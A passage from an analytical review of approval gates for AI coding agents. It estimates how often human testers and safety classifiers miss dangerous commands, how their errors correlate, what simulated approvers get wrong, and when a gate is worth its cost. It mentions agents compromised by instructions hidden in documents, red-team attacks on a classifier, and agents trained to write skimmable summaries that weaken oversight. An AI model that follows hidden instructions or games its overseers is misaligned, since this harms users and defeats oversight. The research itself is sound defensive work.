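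People who missed a defect seldom knew they had been careless. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Finding a silent defect in code differs from judging a command, but these ratings suggest that asking users how closely they check an agent's requests would reveal little about α.

Few people notice that an agent has been compromised when nobody tells them to look for trouble. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks with an agent, such as choosing a candidate from several résumés. The agent had been compromised, for example by instructions hidden in one of the documents. With a single disclaimer at the start, only 8.6% noticed anything odd. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. These figures are probably too high, because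 Li and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything and counted "unsure" as noticing. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the precision of the comparison is unclear.

The 8.6% counts people who noticed a problem, not people who rejected a dangerous action, and these people had no specific dangerous action to approve. Still, it is closer to the catch rate of Anthropic's testers than to any result from people whose main task was to review requests. Even with the interrupting alert, three quarters of people were still unaware of a problem, although the alert appeared when the agent's output looked suspicious and so gave them a much better reason to look than an ordinary permission prompt does.

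No study has yet varied only how often danger appears, keeping the commands and the interface the same. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary this frequency, because they expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

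## Whether people and models miss the same actions

A gate can require two approvers, such as a classifier and a person, to accept an action before it runs. The second approver is useful only if it catches actions that the first one misses. Whether people and models miss the same actions also matters to researchers who use a language model to simulate a human approver, because a model that misses different actions than a person does is a poor substitute, even if it misses the same number.

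### Two verdicts on the same commands

Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers saw. The classifier caught 937 and the testers 143. Only the classifier caught 800, and only a tester caught 6. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester accepted | 800 | 110 | 910 |
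| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the misses were independent, testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16, but they caught 6, about 5%. Requiring both to accept therefore lowers α from the classifier's 11.0% to 10.4%. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts 9.5%, which overstates the benefit of adding a person by a factor of about 2.6.

The result is much worse if the person can overrule the classifier. The 116 commands the classifier allowed would run, and so would the 800 it blocked but a tester accepted, giving an α of 87%. This is probably too pessimistic, because a warning would make many people look harder. But auto mode's fallback to manual approval after repeated blocks has the same weakness.

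The 5% is based on only six catches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so the shortfall from 13.6% is unlikely to be chance if each command is a separate case. But Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands the test used. If the 116 were a few commands repeated many times, the uncertainty is considerably larger.

Inattention may also hide how similarly people and the classifier judge commands. Suppose only 15% of testers read the command and the rest accepted it unread. To produce the results in the table, those readers must have caught about 97% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 34% of those it allowed. If everyone read that carefully, people's miss rate α would be 9.5%, and 7.2% of the dangerous commands would get past both checks. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes independence, would predict only 1.0%. So getting people to pay attention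 would make the gate safer but the independence assumption much more misleading.

### Joint misses with correlated errors

For two approvers with false-accept rates α₁ and α₂, the share of dangerous actions that both accept is

α₁α₂ + φ√(α₁(1 − α₁)α₂(1 − α₂))

Here φ is the phi coefficient, the correlation between the two approvers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the approvers miss exactly the same actions. If each has an α of 10%, the share of dangerous actions that both accept is 1% at φ = 0, 4.6% at φ = 0.4 and 10% at φ = 1.

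In Anthropic's test, φ, the correlation between the two approvers' misses, is 0.09. The highest it could be is 0.14, because the approvers' miss rates are 11% and 86%, and they can't both miss more than the 11% that the better one misses. A low φ is therefore weak evidence that a second check is worth having.

For a panel of *k* approvers with an average correlation of φ̄, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

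*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors (φ̄) was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/φ̄, or about 2.6.

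The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. An approval gate could instead require every approver to accept, so that it would miss an unsafe action only when all of them were wrong at once. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. That 5.1% is still far below the best model's error rate of 28%, so requiring unanimity would reduce misses considerably. But all nine were right on only 29% of items, so if they made errors at the same rates on safe actions, a unanimous gate would reject 71% of those actions.

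Kohli also tested whether the models were just failing on the items people find hard, as measured by disagreement among annotators. Those items explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any dataset. People who read carefully might therefore catch some of the mistakes models share. The testers in Anthropic's study caught few of these mistakes, but most of those testers may not have been reading.

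### When the approver resembles the agent

Correlated errors are also a problem when a single model approves another model's actions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often pairs of models gave the same answers than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models, without using an answer key.

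The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

At an approval gate, this kind of similarity can raise α a great deal, because the approver sees only the actions that the agent chose to propose. A well-meaning agent proposes a harmful action when it wrongly believes the action is safe, so the harmful actions that reach the approver are ones a similar model has already misjudged. Suppose the agent and the approver would each make this mistake on 10% of the harmful options the agent considers. Then α is 10% if their mistakes are independent, but 46% if φ is 0.4. A test that used dangerous actions from another source would not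 measure this effect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture share more errors, which supports choosing an approver from a different company than the agent's. It also found more shared errors among accurate models. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models when comparing only models from different developers, though their tests used multiple-choice questions and they don't claim to have found the cause. Choosing an approver from a different company may therefore become less effective as models improve.

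Results from 2026 are even less encouraging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models tested, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Among smaller open models, pairs of judges from the same family shared more errors than other pairs on one dataset and fewer on another.

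Wrong reference labels may account for part of the 0.56 correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong, accurate judges would all appear to make the same mistakes on those items. At this level of accuracy, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.4 between judges whose real errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim report that label errors hardly affect their estimate for ten open-model judges, but those judges made so many more errors of their own that this result is weak evidence about the leading models.

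### Choosing a second approver

In the same study, the leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models, which were right about 66% of the time. The table applies these figures to a gate where both approvers must accept an action. It assumes that each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors are the same for dangerous and safe actions.

| Second approver, added to one with 8% errors | Dangerous actions that both accept | Safe actions that at least one rejects |
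|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| Equally accurate, independent | 0.6% | 15% |
| Equally accurate, φ = 0.56 | 4.8% | 11% |
| Small open model with 34% errors, φ = 0.07 | 3.6% | 38% |

The small model catches more of the first approver's misses than a second leading model does, despite making four times as many errors. But it rejects so many safe actions that few users would tolerate it as a full approver. It could instead flag actions for closer review.

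Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that replacing one or two strong models in a panel with weaker ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong models had been duplicating each other. The original panels consisted of the five or seven most accurate of 32 models. The models removed ranked in the top six, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower.

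Giving a classifier more information may help more than having a different model or person review the same prompt. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier for Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. In the other test, testers caught only 5% of the classifier's misses, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks and commands were different.

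### A model in place of a person

Researchers who use a model to simulate a human approver want it to make the same mistakes as people. On Anthropic's commands, a simulation that used the classifier in place of the person would have set α at 11% instead of 86%. Anthropic built the classifier to block dangerous actions, not to imitate people, so this difference isn't a fault in it.

The classifier also can't predict which commands people will accept. It agreed with the testers on 247 of the 1,053 commands, or 23%, when chance alone would produce 22%. A simulated person who accepted every command would have agreed with the testers 86% of the time.

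The gap may be smaller in real use. In the flagged sessions described earlier, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those run in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. However, the people who choose auto mode may differ from those who choose manual approval.

A model from the agent's own family could also miss dangers that a careful person would catch, because it might misjudge an action's safety in the same way as the agent. A stand-in can therefore be too strict with obvious dangers and too lenient with the agent's honest mistakes. These errors may partly cancel in the average α, but that wouldn't make the simulation more realistic.

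Using many models doesn't reliably reproduce the variety among people. Li, Yu and Li compared the spread of answers from 32 models with the spread among human annotators on three sets of language questions. The models' answers approximated the human spread with about as much error as answers from two to four randomly chosen people. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than about four people.

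### Simulated users who approve broken work

Researchers can instead instruct a model to behave like a particular person, but then they have to check that it does. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluation methods from three earlier studies could detect a simulated user who approves too much. They had a model replay real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like apps and documents. In one version, they told the simulated user to accept the agent's work despite errors or missing requirements. They then scored both versions with the earlier methods.

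The combined scores from those methods were higher for the users who accepted broken work than for the normal users. One method, VISTA, checks whether a simulated user stays consistent with a profile. Across 200 paired samples of 100 sessions, each of its three measures scored the normal users higher at most 1% of the time. A user who approves everything can stay polite and on topic, so a consistency check detects few problems.

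Zhou and colleagues propose comparing how often real and simulated users take actions such as reporting a bug, asking for a change or telling the agent to proceed. The comparison identified the altered group every time when all of that group's users approved broken work, but it did no better than chance when half or fewer did. This is a serious limitation for simulating approvers, because a realistic group would contain both careful and careless people.

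Simulated users also approve inadequate work without being told to. In one replay, a simulated user who had asked for a logo and banner called one agent's image files "perfect". When another agent delivered text prompts for making the images elsewhere, the same simulated user called those "perfect" too. In a different replay, the simulated user noticed that an image fell short of the requested 8K resolution but approved it anyway, a concession the real user never made.

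Lenient simulated users can be realistic, since real people accept bad work too. Another measure in the study is how much more often users respond negatively after an agent's error than after an error-free step. On this measure, simulated users told to accept broken work came closer to real users than normal simulated users did in about 88% of samples, though the range of differences includes zero. One possible reason is that the normal simulated users objected to errors more than real people do.

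For an approval gate, that measure is (1 − α) − β, the catch rate minus the false-reject rate. It can't replace separate measurements of α and β. An approver with an α of 55% and a β of 8% scores 37 points, as does one with an α of 20% and a β of 43%, although the first misses nearly three times as many dangerous actions.

Even clear instructions don't guarantee the intended behavior. For *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) read 50 conversations between agents and a user simulated by GPT-4o in a test of airline customer service. In 11 of them, the simulated user departed from its instructions, for instance by leaving out details or contradicting the goals it was given, though this didn't always make the task fail. GPT-4o is an old model, but the breaches that Jain and Sandhu found in 2026 suggest that the problem persists. A researcher who tells a model to miss 86% of dangerous commands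 should therefore count how many it actually misses.

### Fitting a model to human decisions

A better remedy is to collect people's decisions and adjust the model's acceptances to match them. The simplest version needs only the table of Anthropic's commands. The simulated person accepts a dangerous command with probability 800/937 (85%) if the classifier blocks it and 110/116 (95%) if the classifier allows it. On average, this reproduces the testers' α and the number of commands that both approvers missed.

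A more flexible version uses the model's estimate *q* of the probability that an action is safe, and the number *n* of requests the person has already seen:

Pr(person accepts) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*a* + *bq* + *gn*]))

The researcher estimates *a*, *b* and *g* from people's decisions. The constant *a* represents people's general readiness to accept, *b* how closely their judgments follow the model's, and *g* how acceptance changes over a session. If *b* is close to zero, the model's judgment doesn't help predict their decisions.

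Adjusting *a* alone until α matches isn't enough, because an approver who rejects at random can have the same α. The fit therefore needs people's decisions on both safe and dangerous requests. It also needs enough kinds of request to show where people and the model differ, since the browser game showed that people miss some kinds of danger far more often than others.

Several people should judge each request, so that researchers can tell whether a mistake came from a confusing command or a careless person. Li, Yu and Li could compare models with the full range of human opinion because each of their language questions had many human labels. Collecting equivalent data for approvals would require many participants, because dangerous requests have to stay rare or people will start looking for them. If each person sees one dangerous request, measuring an α near 86% to within 5 percentage points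 takes about 180 people. Measuring it for two interfaces, both early and late in a session, takes about 720.

The fitted model should then be tested on people and requests that it wasn't fitted to. If the simulation includes a second approver, the test should also measure how often both approvers miss the same action. On Anthropic's commands, a simulated person with the right α but errors independent of the classifier's would miss about 100 of the commands that the classifier also missed, while the real testers missed 110 of them.

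## When a fallible gate is worth its cost

An approver who misses most dangerous actions can still be worth having if the harm the approver prevents outweighs the time that reviews and mistaken rejections take.

### The break-even miss rate

Of the actions that a gate holds for review, let *p* be the share that are dangerous. Let *H* be the average harm when a dangerous one runs, *L* the loss when the approver rejects a safe one, and *c* the burden of reviewing one action. *H*, *L* and *c* are all measured in minutes of the user's time so that they can be added.

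Without a gate, the expected cost of the action is *pH*. With one, it is *p*α*H* for dangers the approver misses, plus (1 − *p*)β*L* for mistaken rejections, plus *c*. The net value of the review is the difference:

*V* = *p*(1 − α)*H* − (1 − *p*)β*L* − *c*

Setting *V* to zero gives the highest α at which the gate still pays for itself:

α* = 1 − [(1 − *p*)β*L* + *c*] / (*pH*)

Suppose that 1% of held actions are dangerous and each would take 1,000 minutes (about two working days) to put right. A review takes half a minute, a mistaken rejection wastes 5 minutes, and the approver rejects 3% of safe actions. The gate then breaks even if the approver misses about 93.5% of dangerous actions (α ≈ 93.5%). The table compares the 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's testers with the rate of about 95% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

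| Minutes per 1,000 reviews | α = 86.4% | α = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | +1,360 | +500 |
| Mistaken rejections | −149 | −149 |
| Time spent reviewing | −500 | −500 |
| Net value | +711 | −149 |

A gate is still worth its cost when its approver catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, but not when the approver catches only 5%. The loss at 5% nearly disappears if approvers also reject only 0.5% of safe actions late in a session.

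The result depends heavily on what share of held actions is dangerous. At α = 86.4%, the gate loses more time than it saves once fewer than about 1 held action in 210 is dangerous. If the share is 1 in 1,000, the break-even α drops to 35%, and both Anthropic's testers and the people who used Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt are above that. The half minute allowed per request covers reading it, but an agent may also sit idle until its user returns. If waiting adds one more minute per request on average, the gate in the left-hand column loses 289 minutes instead of gaining 711.

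Better evidence takes longer to read but can easily be worth the extra time. On the earlier estimate for rare danger, users would miss 78% of dangerous actions with Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt and 48% with the ledger. They would also reject 2.1% of safe actions with the prompt and 4.3% with the ledger. At the median reading times in that study, a review would be worth 1.8 minutes with the prompt and 4.4 with the ledger, a gain of about two and a half minutes for 17 more seconds of reading.

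The formula breaks down when rejections are frequent, because a loss of 5 minutes per mistaken rejection is realistic only if rejections are occasional and the agent can work around them. If the gate blocked every action unread, the user would lose everything the agent was going to do, but the formula would show a gain of 5 minutes per action, since the average action carries 10 minutes of expected harm. With these figures, running the agent without a gate is worthwhile only if its average safe action is worth more than 10 minutes.

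### The same calculation for a model approver

For a model approver, researchers have measured α and β fairly well on particular test sets. The other inputs are still guesses.

| Input | Person | Anthropic's classifier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 86.4% | 17%, or 70.3% on ambiguous requests | Measured |
| β | 3% | 0.4%, or 31.9% on ambiguous requests | Measured for the classifier; for people, the share of all prompts they reject |
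| *c* | 0.5 minutes | 0.02 minutes | Assumed |
| *L* | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| *p* | 1% | 1% | Assumed |
| *H* | 1,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes | Assumed |

With the classifier's error rates on real actions, each of its reviews is worth about 8.3 minutes, while a review by the person is worth 0.7 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the dangerous actions the classifier catches. Its short review time matters more when dangerous actions are rare, because the classifier would still save more time than it uses if only 1 action in 20,000 were dangerous.

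With the gate's error rates on ambiguous requests, a review gains only 1.4 minutes. Even that figure is misleading, because vetoing the same share of actions at random would gain 1.6 minutes. The whole gain comes from stopping an agent that is very dangerous under these figures.

The base rate *p* is the hardest input to estimate. Test sets can't be used to estimate it because their designers choose how many dangerous actions to include. By the counts in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of the 253 actions in the ambiguous-request benchmark are dangerous. Block counts from daily use don't work either, because they include safe actions blocked by mistake. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block by the classifier, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But if a session has 26 reviewed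 actions, a β of 0.4% would produce a block in 10% of sessions even if no action were dangerous.

### Comparing one agent with and without a gate

A simulation can replace some of these guesses by running one base model autonomously and then behind a gate, once for each approver model. Everything except the approver should stay the same:

- the model version, its settings and the software around it
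- the tools, credentials and starting files
- the tasks, random seeds and limit on steps
- the rule that decides which actions the gate holds, and whether the agent may retry
- the checks that decide whether the task succeeded and whether harm occurred

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends comparing results task by task, because the matched differences are less uncertain than a difference between two averages. The check for success has to be independent of the agent. In one set of runs it describes, a model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

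Two extra runs test the gate itself. An approver who accepts everything should produce the same results as no gate, and any difference means the gate affects the agent in some way other than by rejecting actions. An approver who rejects everything should prevent every held action from changing the environment. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. A third control, the random veto described earlier, shows how much of the benefit comes from merely stopping the agent.

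The researcher then varies the quantities that nobody knows precisely:

| Quantity | Range to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| α and β for people | From 24% and 14% to 95% and 0.5% | Tests with different interfaces and amounts of danger |
| α and β for a model | From 17% and 0.4% to 70% and 32% | Real actions and ambiguous requests |
| *p* | 0.1% to 10% | No good measurement from daily use |
| *H* | 10 to 100,000 minutes | From a scratch file to a production database |
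| *c* for people | 0.25 to 2 minutes | Reading time, with or without waiting |
| Chance that a second verdict repeats the first | 0 to 1 | Retries |
| Share of sessions that bypass the gate | 0 to 50% | A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start this way |

α and β should vary in pairs, because a grid that combines the lowest α with the lowest β describes approvers who may not exist.

The results are best reported as bands that show each approver model's lowest and highest values across its plausible settings. Harm and task success need separate bands, since an approver can improve one while worsening the other. Random variation between runs should also be reported separately, because more runs will reduce it but won't narrow a band that comes from not knowing α.

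In an invented example, an agent has 100 tasks of 50 actions each. The gate holds every action, and 10 of the 5,000 are dangerous, with an average harm of 1,000 minutes. Without a gate, the agent finishes every task, and each is worth 250 minutes. A mistaken rejection ends the task one time in 50, so *L* is 5 minutes.

| Approver | Dangerous actions that run | Tasks finished | Minutes gained over no gate |
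|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 100 | +7,500 |
| Fixed error rates | 2.4 to 8.6 | 87 to 97 | −1,900 to +1,800 |
| Stakes-dependent | 8.2 to 8.7 | 97 | +500 to +5,000 |
| Tires during each task | 1.3 to 8.9 | 97 | −2,100 to +5,500 |
| Defers to the agent | 3.0 to 5.1 | 90 to 96 | +1,400 to +2,100 |
| Weaker model | 1.7 to 7.0 | 73 to 100 | −4,000 to +8,100 |

The fixed-error band runs from the ledger users' error rates to those of Anthropic's testers. The tiring approver either follows Turan's curve with a capacity of 25 or catches 17% of dangerous actions at first, with that share falling steadily to 5%. The deferring approver sees an agent that states either 90% or 99% confidence, as in the earlier example. The model has the classifier's two pairs of error rates.

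Whether the gate is better than running the agent autonomously depends on the approver's error rates. A researcher who assumed the approver is always right would conclude that the gate saves 7,500 minutes. With the same agent, tasks and gate, but an approver with the testers' error rates, running the agent autonomously saves 1,900 minutes.

Counting the dangerous actions that run can also give the wrong ranking. In the stakes-dependent rows, nine of the ten dangerous actions are minor and cause a loss of 100 minutes each, while the tenth is serious and causes a loss of 9,100. The approver misses 90% of the minor actions and either 10% or 60% of the serious one. At the 60% rate, 8.7 dangerous actions run, slightly more than the 8.6 with the testers' fixed error rates, yet the gate still gains 500 minutes because it stops the serious action 40% of the time.

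At its best, the weaker model beats the person who is always right, because the 2,500 minutes that person spends reviewing outweigh the 1.7 dangerous actions the model lets through. At its worst, the model has the highest cost of any approver in the table, so a researcher would need to know how many of the agent's real requests are ambiguous before choosing it.

### Choosing when to ask

The formula gives the value of one review but not the best time for it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this timing for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. They watched eight people supervise agents and found a common routine: people checked the result and, if it was wrong, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo the rest. Their model uses the agent's accuracy at each step and the time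 each part of this routine takes to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

In a test with 48 people and three simulated tasks, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Completion time fell by about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but rose by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

The model assumes that users judge every step they check correctly, and that if a step passes, all the steps before it are correct too. In the preliminary study, real users failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings where it was debatable what counted as an error. In the other three, people playing a cooking game saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the error began.

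Adding a miss rate can change the schedule of checks. Suppose a task has 16 steps, each correct 91% of the time. A check takes 10 seconds, and so does redoing a step. The first eight steps have a 53% chance of containing an error, and catching it halfway saves the agent from carrying out the last eight twice. A halfway check therefore saves about 32 seconds on average if the user never misses an error, and nothing if the user misses 76% of them. This understates the harm of a miss, because a user who believes the first half is correct will later search for the error in the wrong place.

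The model also compares schedules only by the time they take. If every step is 99% accurate, its best schedule for a 16-step task is one check at the end. That works for filling a shopping cart, which the user can still correct, but the check comes too late if step 3 deletes a database. Zhou and colleagues recognize this and suggest accounting for money and risk as well, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

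### What the field data can establish

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Data from real use is therefore valuable, even when it is hard to interpret.

The most direct comparison, mentioned earlier, is between sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level the company tested.

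The main problem is selection. Users chose their own mode, and those working on production systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves, which would put more of the serious accidents in the manual group. Flagging adds a second kind of selection. Suppose that both modes cause serious harm in 6.3 of every 10,000 sessions and the monitoring flags all of these. If it flags 100 sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 260 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, as reported, even though the modes are equally safe. Auto mode could plausibly trigger more flags because its sessions run longer. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm, so a comparison per action might favor auto mode even more.

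People don't necessarily review every action in a manual session. Many users have rules that let broad classes of commands run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from actions that nobody saw. A fairer test would randomly assign accounts to a default mode and compare all their sessions, flagged or not, by the mode assigned rather than the mode used.

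The same selection problem affects the claim that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Teams that were already delegating more to agents had more reason to adopt auto mode.

Bypassing is easier to interpret because it removes the gate altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, and Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time either used the bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. If a person catches 13.6% of dangerous actions but a quarter of sessions bypass the gate, the gate stops about 10% overall, assuming dangerous actions are equally common in both kinds of session. A stricter gate can easily stop fewer dangerous actions than a lenient one if it leads more users to bypass it. An approver who catches 76% of dangerous actions but leads 70% of users to bypass the gate stops 23% overall,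 while one who catches half and leads only 10% to bypass it stops 45%.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* studied 290 reports of file damage. Of those with a known outcome, 40% involved files that users could not fully recover, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. To reduce this harm, the paper proposes a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them at the end. The filesystem asks for permission in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak.

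In a test of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using this filesystem noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

Undo lowers *H* in the formula. If it cuts the time lost to a bad deletion from 1,000 minutes to 20, and 1% of actions are dangerous, the expected harm per action is 0.2 minutes. Even a perfect approver who spends half a minute on each action would then take more time than they save. But undo only helps if somebody notices the damage, and in 18% of the reports where this was known, the user found out late or not at all. The user in the test also had to spot the three remaining problems in a list of changes, so α still belongs in the calculation.

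### Positions on human approval as policy

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't perform the oversight these policies assign to them. Such policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

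Poor oversight can still be useful, which answers part of Green's objection. The approver with an α of 86.4%, for example, removes 13.6% of the harm. But the objection also concerns what people do because they believe the gate works. If that belief leads an organization to give its agent enough extra work or access to produce 16% more dangerous actions, the benefit is gone. Requiring evidence before deployment would address this, because an organization that knew its approvers missed 86% of dangerous actions would have less reason to extend the agent's access.

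Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that current oversight works badly but want to repair it. They argue that supervising agents weakens the attention and skill that supervision needs, and that developers should treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. An interface could prompt users to record their own view before they see the agent's proposal or to state what assumption an approval rests on, and it could group related changes for review. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff, have people practice the work without AI, and make sure the person approving an action doesn't benefit from it.

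They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, tired approvers will teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. They also argue that better explanations aren't enough, because explanations can mislead and can't fix an exhausting schedule. Finally, they say we can't count on better-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary, because that relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and training on user preferences may reward the agreeable outputs that weaken oversight.

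Their case that current practice is harmful is stronger than the evidence for their remedies. Much of the support comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports, and some of the proposals are new. Extra steps also raise *c*. An interface that adds a minute to each review has to lower α by 1/(*pH*) to break even. If 1% of actions are dangerous and each causes a loss of 1,000 minutes, α has to fall by 10 percentage points. If only 0.1% are dangerous, it has to fall by 100 points, which is impossible if the reviewer already catches any dangerous actions. Questions that make people stop and think are therefore best kept for a few consequential requests, which is broadly what Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

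Anthropic has moved furthest from human approval. It made its classifier the default approver in Claude Code in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The formula shows when both recommendations make sense, even though people in the company's own test caught only 5% of the dangerous commands its classifier allowed. If 1% of actions are dangerous and the classifier misses 11% of those, about 0.11% of the actions it allows are dangerous. A second review by a person who catches 5% of them is worthwhile only if the average harm exceeds about 188 hours. Few mistakes in an ordinary project do that much harm, but losing a production database could. If the reviewer read carefully enough to catch half of the classifier's misses, the review would be worthwhile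 at about 19 hours of harm. Anthropic's advice is therefore reasonable for production changes, provided the reviewer knows that these rare requests need careful attention.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't set a catch rate. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it requires overseers to be able to monitor a system for anomalies, interpret its outputs, override or disregard them, and stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at every decision.

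The duties don't apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The stand-alone category covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It would probably include an agent that screens job applicants but not an ordinary coding assistant.

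*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more testable standard for banks, in which institutions make specific, falsifiable claims about each agent. At one of its autonomy levels, a person must approve every material action after seeing exactly what it will affect. An institution's claim to operate at a given level fails if its approval logs show reflexive acceptance.

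A high approval rate can't establish that approvers aren't paying attention. Very short review times are more suspicious, but an experienced user can recognize a routine command in a second. To find out whether approvers are paying attention, the institution has to know which requests they should have rejected.

### Planting test requests

An operator can check whether an approver catches dangerous requests by occasionally planting one whose correct answer is known. Mitchell and colleagues call these tests canaries and suggest giving an approver who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was similar, but each tester saw only one planted request.

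A safe version of the test could replace the text of a pending request on the approver's screen with a planted command and record the answer. The software would then reveal the test and show the real request for a separate decision. It must never run the planted command or treat the answer as approval of the real request, which the approver hadn't yet seen. Revealing the test also gives the approver feedback that ordinary approvals rarely provide.

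Measuring an approver's detection rate using only real dangerous requests would take far too long. Jarmak gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so each miss lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. An operator who plants requests can choose how many dangerous cases to include.

Measuring an α near 86% to within 10 points takes about 45 planted requests. If one request in 200 is planted and each user handles 50 requests a day, collecting them takes 180 working days for one person but only four for a team of 45. The method is therefore much better suited to measuring a team than an individual. The planted requests add only 0.5% to the number of reviews.

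The planted requests should vary in severity and in how well they hide the danger. Planting only obviously destructive commands would not measure how well approvers catch disguised ones. To estimate β, the operator should also plant harmless requests that look alarming, or have experts check a sample of rejected requests. Otherwise approvers could score perfectly by rejecting anything unusual.

Testing also changes what it measures. If 1 real request in 1,000 is dangerous and 5 in 1,000 are tests, most of the dangerous requests people see are planted. People will probably become more watchful, as they did in the baggage-screening experiments, so the measured α will be lower than it was before testing. The extra watchfulness is useful if the tests continue, but the estimate won't hold after they stop. It may also not hold for a new version of the agent that makes fewer mistakes, because users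 may relax. Hsu and colleagues would require at least partial retesting after important changes to a system, and the same rule makes sense for its approvers.

Mitchell and colleagues note that monitoring approvers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. Approvers whose pay depended on their scores would learn to recognize the tests, and α could then rise on real requests while the measured rate fell. Reporting results only for teams would reduce both risks, and 45 tests are too few to rank individuals fairly anyway.
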